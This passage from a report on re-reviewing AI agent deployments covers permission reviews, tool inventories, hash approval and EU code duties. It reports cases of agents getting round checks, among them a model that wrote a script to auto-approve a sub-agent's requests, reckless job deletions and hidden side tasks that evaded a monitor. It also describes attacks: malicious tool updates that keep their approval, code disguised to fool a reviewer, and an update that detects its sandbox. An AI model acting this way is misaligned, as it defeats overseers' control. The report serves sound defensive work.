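A single coverage figure can be misleading, because a team that tested 17 of the matrix's 20 cells could claim 85% coverage even if the other three held the worst harms. A list of the untested claims, ordered by the severity of their worst case and with the reason each was omitted, is more useful. The person who approves the deployment can then fund another test, remove a permission or knowingly accept the risk.

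The matrix doesn't cover the setting either, because it lists only affordances and harms. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic realized that it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such an exercise to its tests and thinks other gaps probably remain. Adding three two-way distinctions to the matrix (a solvable or impossible task, a small or large reasoning budget, a test or production scaffold) would turn 20 cells into 160. Few teams could test them all, so the report should state which settings each result covers.

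METR's investigation at OpenAI is a good model for this kind of reporting. METR states the period it and OpenAI agreed to cover, and notes that almost all the transcripts it reviewed came from the later part. It warns that its data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and it lists questions it did not investigate, including whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances.

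## When a changed tool or permission calls for a new review

A threat model and the test results that depend on it describe a deployment as it was on a particular date. Both can become wrong when the deployment changes. Seven kinds of change should prompt a new review.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Where a reviewer would see it |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The list of dangerous combinations | The scaffold's tool list |
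| Wider scope on an existing tool | The record of what the tool reads, changes or contacts | Access settings, though often not the tool's description |
| A silent tool update | Every conclusion based on the old code | The code itself |
| A new shared service | The assumption that separate agents can't help one another | The records of all the agents that use it |
| A tool the agent wrote itself | The inventory, which has no entry for it | The agent's workspace and saved skills |
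| Inherited instructions that switch off checks | The limits listed for sub-agents | Instruction files, and probes run from inside a sub-agent |
| A more capable model | Test results from weaker attackers | Nowhere in the inventory |

Usually only the first two are requested. The others can happen without anyone deciding to change what the agent may do. In the job deletion at Anthropic, for example, old instructions caused sub-agents to start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's tests and behavior, describes an earlier version of the model that loosened such checks itself. After the scaffold blocked it from starting another agent without permission checks, the model started one with the usual checks and wrote a script that automatically approved the new agent's requests. Anthropic found sub-agents with looser permissions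 than the user probably intended in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs.

A more capable model may be able to use routes that were always open but that no earlier model could find. Training can also prepare a model to use a particular weakness. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, agents created a second message board. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and its internet access were available. OpenAI does not establish that this training taught them how to do it, but a reviewer who checked only the repaired service would have missed the change in the model.

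A new tool can also bring out behavior that earlier tests could not trigger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to insert bugs in code, but the model did so only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reports that its alignment audit missed this model, although its monitoring detected the harmful behavior. The model would not have inserted these bugs in the company's normal internal use at the time, but a new tool or scaffold could have changed that. Giving an agent a memory file is therefore a reason to repeat behavioral tests, even if the file contains nothing sensitive.

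### Comparing the old and new inventories

When something changes, the reviewer can work through four steps:

1. Fill in a new record for the changed item, using live probes, and compare it field by field with the last reviewed version.
2. Write each difference as a fact, add any rules the new item calls for, and run the if-then rules from the new facts.
3. Decide which old test results still hold.
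4. Test the claims that are open again, then approve, restrict or refuse the change.

The second step is much shorter than the original analysis. If the reviewer has already analyzed twelve tools together, a thirteenth adds 4,096 new sets, including 12 pairs and 66 triples. The old sets need to be analyzed again only if someone has removed a limit, such as a network filter. For the new sets, a program only has to consider rules with at least one new condition, and it can stop when those rules produce nothing new.

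Deciding which old test results still hold takes more judgment. An attack that succeeded before the change probably still works unless the change removed something it used. A failed attack remains good evidence only if the test still meets the carry-over condition on reach and red-team ability. Strictly, a tool that adds reach reopens every claim that the red team failed to prove. A reviewer without time to repeat every test can retest the claims that the new facts affect and those with the worst outcomes. The reviewer should mark the rest with the date of their last test, because skipping them assumes the rules are complete.

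When the model becomes more capable, the inventory comparison shows no difference, so it can't narrow the review. The red team should repeat its failed attacks with attackers at least as capable as the new model.

### One change from request to decision

Suppose the coding agent has twelve tools and its team requests a thirteenth, called "retry job". Jobs often fail because they run out of memory. The tool would let the agent raise a failed job's memory limit and resubmit it.

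The new record shows that the agent launches jobs under its own account, but a retry service resubmits them under the service's account. Probes also show that the service accepts changes to any job setting, although the tool's description lists only memory.

The reviewer adds the fact that the agent can make the retry service submit a job with settings the agent chooses. The cluster's rule protecting the team's deployment credential rejects only jobs from the agent's own account. Applying the if-then rules shows that the agent can obtain the credential by launching a job that fails and retrying it with the credential attached. This makes "launch jobs" and "retry job", one of the 12 new pairs, a dangerous combination in which the retry service is the confused deputy.

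The red team's 300 failed attempts to get a decoy credential are now weak evidence, because the new route avoids the rule they tested. The reviewer also has to recheck the finding that jobs have no wider network access than the agent, since retried jobs might run under different network rules. The finding that the agent can delete other teams' jobs still holds.

The reviewer launches a job designed to fail, then retries it with the decoy attached. The retried job returns the decoy, which proves the claim. A second probe shows that retried jobs follow the same network rules as other jobs.

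The team keeps the tool but moves the credential to a separate namespace and allows the retry service to change only the memory limit. Either repair alone would block this route, but the second depends on code that another team maintains. The reviewer tests each repair with the other switched off, approves the tool for the current version of the retry service, and lists any update to that service as a reason for another review.

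### Updates that keep the old approval

Many scaffolds would not enforce that last condition. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a tool's permissions could persist after its code changed. They first had a harmless tool approved, such as one that tidied text, then replaced it with an update that did the same job but also did something forbidden. Depending on the test, the update sent a fake credential to an outside destination, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note.

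The forbidden action succeeded in 97.6% of tasks overall, and the agents completed their assigned work in 95.9%. The harmful code ran inside the tool, so the model didn't have to carry out the action itself, and the tool returned only normal results to it. Another version of the attack, in which the update added a request for the model to take an extra step to the tool's description, worked in only 20.2% of tasks in the main experiment.

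Kan and colleagues assume an outsider who controls the tool's updates. An agent could play the same role if it can edit the tool's code or get a change accepted into the tool's source repository. The inventory's entries for writable state should show whether it can.

The researchers then tried three ways of checking updates. Comparing the old and new files didn't work, because harmful updates could be smaller than useful ones. A threshold strict enough to block all three harmful updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones, while a threshold that allowed all 40 legitimate updates blocked only one harmful update.

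A language model reviewing the code rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates when the code was readable. After a commercial protection program was used to disguise the code, the model rejected only 6.7%, and 85.0% of the attacks succeeded.

Running each update in isolation and watching what it did was the most reliable check. It flagged all 30 runs of harmful updates and none of the 30 runs of harmless tools, whether or not the code was disguised. However, the researchers wrote an update that detected the isolated environment, ran harmlessly there, and did harm in ordinary use.

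An isolated run took 112.8 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees. Kan and colleagues consider this expensive for repeated checks, but a round for an agent with thirteen tools would take about 24 minutes and cost about nine cents. Each run covers only one set of inputs and one environment, which is a larger problem than the time or fees.

Approval should apply to the exact code someone examined, not to the tool's name. A scaffold can enforce this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does, by refusing to run any version whose hash nobody has approved. The hash must also cover the other software the tool depends on. This check delays harmless updates until someone approves them, and it doesn't help with a tool on a vendor's server, where the developer can't see the code. There, the developer has to limit what data the tool receives and what its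 answers can cause.

The researchers wrote the tools and triggered the updates themselves, so their results show what a harmful update could do in those scaffolds, but not how common such updates are.

### Tools the agent writes or imports

An agent that writes its own tools can change its set of tools many times a day. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one to unpack an archive. The second let the agent reuse the tool where a security flaw would matter, such as on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Another model judged whether the agent had acted unsafely in the second task.

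The agent failed in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about 34.5% of cases the tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Reviewing each tool's code when the agent wrote it would have missed almost half of the failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients.

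Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would refuse to turn outside code into a tool. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 samples. The best of six models refused 7.28% of them, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. When two of the models were told to assess safety first, their refusal rates rose to about 69%. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again when the agent reuses it, but did not test this.

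Those models are well out of date. In 2026, the code reviewer used by Kan and colleagues caught nearly all readable malicious updates even though it was a small model, but disguised code remains a problem. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but together with the effect of the safety instruction, they suggest that much of the 2025 failure came from agents not looking for danger.

None of the agents in the 2025 experiments was trying to do harm. A hostile agent could deliberately write a flawed tool and then approve it if the developer asked that agent, or a copy of it, to do the review. The safest rule is to let an agent use its own tool within the current sandbox, where the tool gives it no new access, and to review the tool as a new one if the agent saves it for later sessions or shares it with other agents.

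### Anthropic's 24-hour review

In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a review before giving Mythos Preview, a more capable model, wide access to its internal tools. With earlier models, staff could start using a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of agent tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours and gave access only to a small test group.

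Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, looked for deliberate underperformance, and tried to get the model to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused, even under pressure. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, although the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

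The review missed the most concerning behavior that Anthropic eventually saw, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. In most of those incidents, the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task. Anthropic says the review missed this behavior because its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long sessions, the worst behavior was rare, a small test group couldn't reproduce the variety of real use, and the team had little time and so concentrated on blatant failures. The company still considered the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside real scaffolds.

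Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Anthropic's experience supports them when the risk is recklessness, which shows up in ordinary work. Gradual release protects less against an agent that waits for more access before it acts, so it can't replace a control evaluation.

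Monitoring depends on alerts reaching someone. The first stage of Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The second stage, which selects what researchers see, left both out, probably because it focused on the most serious kinds of risk.

### Testing without waiting for a trigger

Regular automated testing can catch changes that nobody reported. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing tools that use its models to test the security of its research environments, including supporting services and their configuration. Automated probes would also check regularly whether controls still work. OpenAI was running the first assessments through its existing red-team process and said it was still working toward "continuous agentic red teaming".

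A nightly test would work well for checking whether a job in the sandbox can reach the internet, because the answer can change when another team edits a setting. But someone has to choose what to test, and if a developer adds a retry service and nobody adds a test for it, the existing tests will keep passing. A developer should keep the inventory comparison and also run fixed probes alongside the models, because fixed probes can't hold back on purpose, as a model might.

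### What the EU code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that provide the most advanced models to reassess risk when tools or integrations change, but only if the change is material. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed this chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

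Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's affordances, such as "access to additional tools", or in how AI systems integrate the model. The provider must also carry out a full risk assessment for such an update, but it can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly reads the code as requiring the full process before major deployment decisions, including a significant update to an existing model.

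A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before putting the change on the market. In other cases, the code only requires the provider to finish within a reasonable time. The assessment of a new tool for internal agents therefore has no fixed deadline, although these agents often have the widest access. It is also debatable whether adding a tool to the scaffold counts as a change "to a model" for the stricter deadline. Even without these triggers, a provider must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.

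The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. For example, a bank that gives its own agent a payment tool has no duty under this chapter to reassess anything, although other laws may apply.

### Full review, tiers and the power to block

Reviewing every change in full would be safest, but it can take more time than reviewers have. If each of a single agent's thirteen tools changes once a month and a full evaluation takes two working days, the reviews would take 312 working days a year. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving requests by habit, as most Claude Code users did.

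Missing an important change can cause far more disruption than a review would. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and suspended many other workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its Astra model. Reviewing one shared package service would have taken little work by comparison, even if the review had caught only part of the problem.

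Tiered review is a reasonable compromise. If an update changes no field in a tool's record, an automated code review and an isolated run may be enough, provided the code is readable. A new tool or a changed field calls for the four-step comparison and tests of the affected claims. A new shared service, a more capable model, or a forbidden outcome that has become possible calls for a new control evaluation.

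Tiers fail if people put changes in the wrong one. The live record should determine the tier, because the requester's description may be incomplete, as it was for the retry tool. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them reaching the top tier. Reviewers should therefore compare each change with the last fully reviewed inventory, and approvals should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months.

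Someone also needs the authority to stop a change. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees safety and security. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would clarify who can pause activity and who can approve restarting it. On-call staff can already end an experiment after a severe alert, and the company expects teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the EU code, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, but the code's measure on responsibilities doesn't give that executive a veto.

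A developer can have the scaffold refuse any tool version that isn't on an approved list. The team that wants a change then has to get approval from a reviewer outside the team, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice the change and stop it. A senior executive could still overrule the reviewer, but should have to sign the decision and set an expiry date for it. The agent must not be able to edit the approved list or use an account that can.
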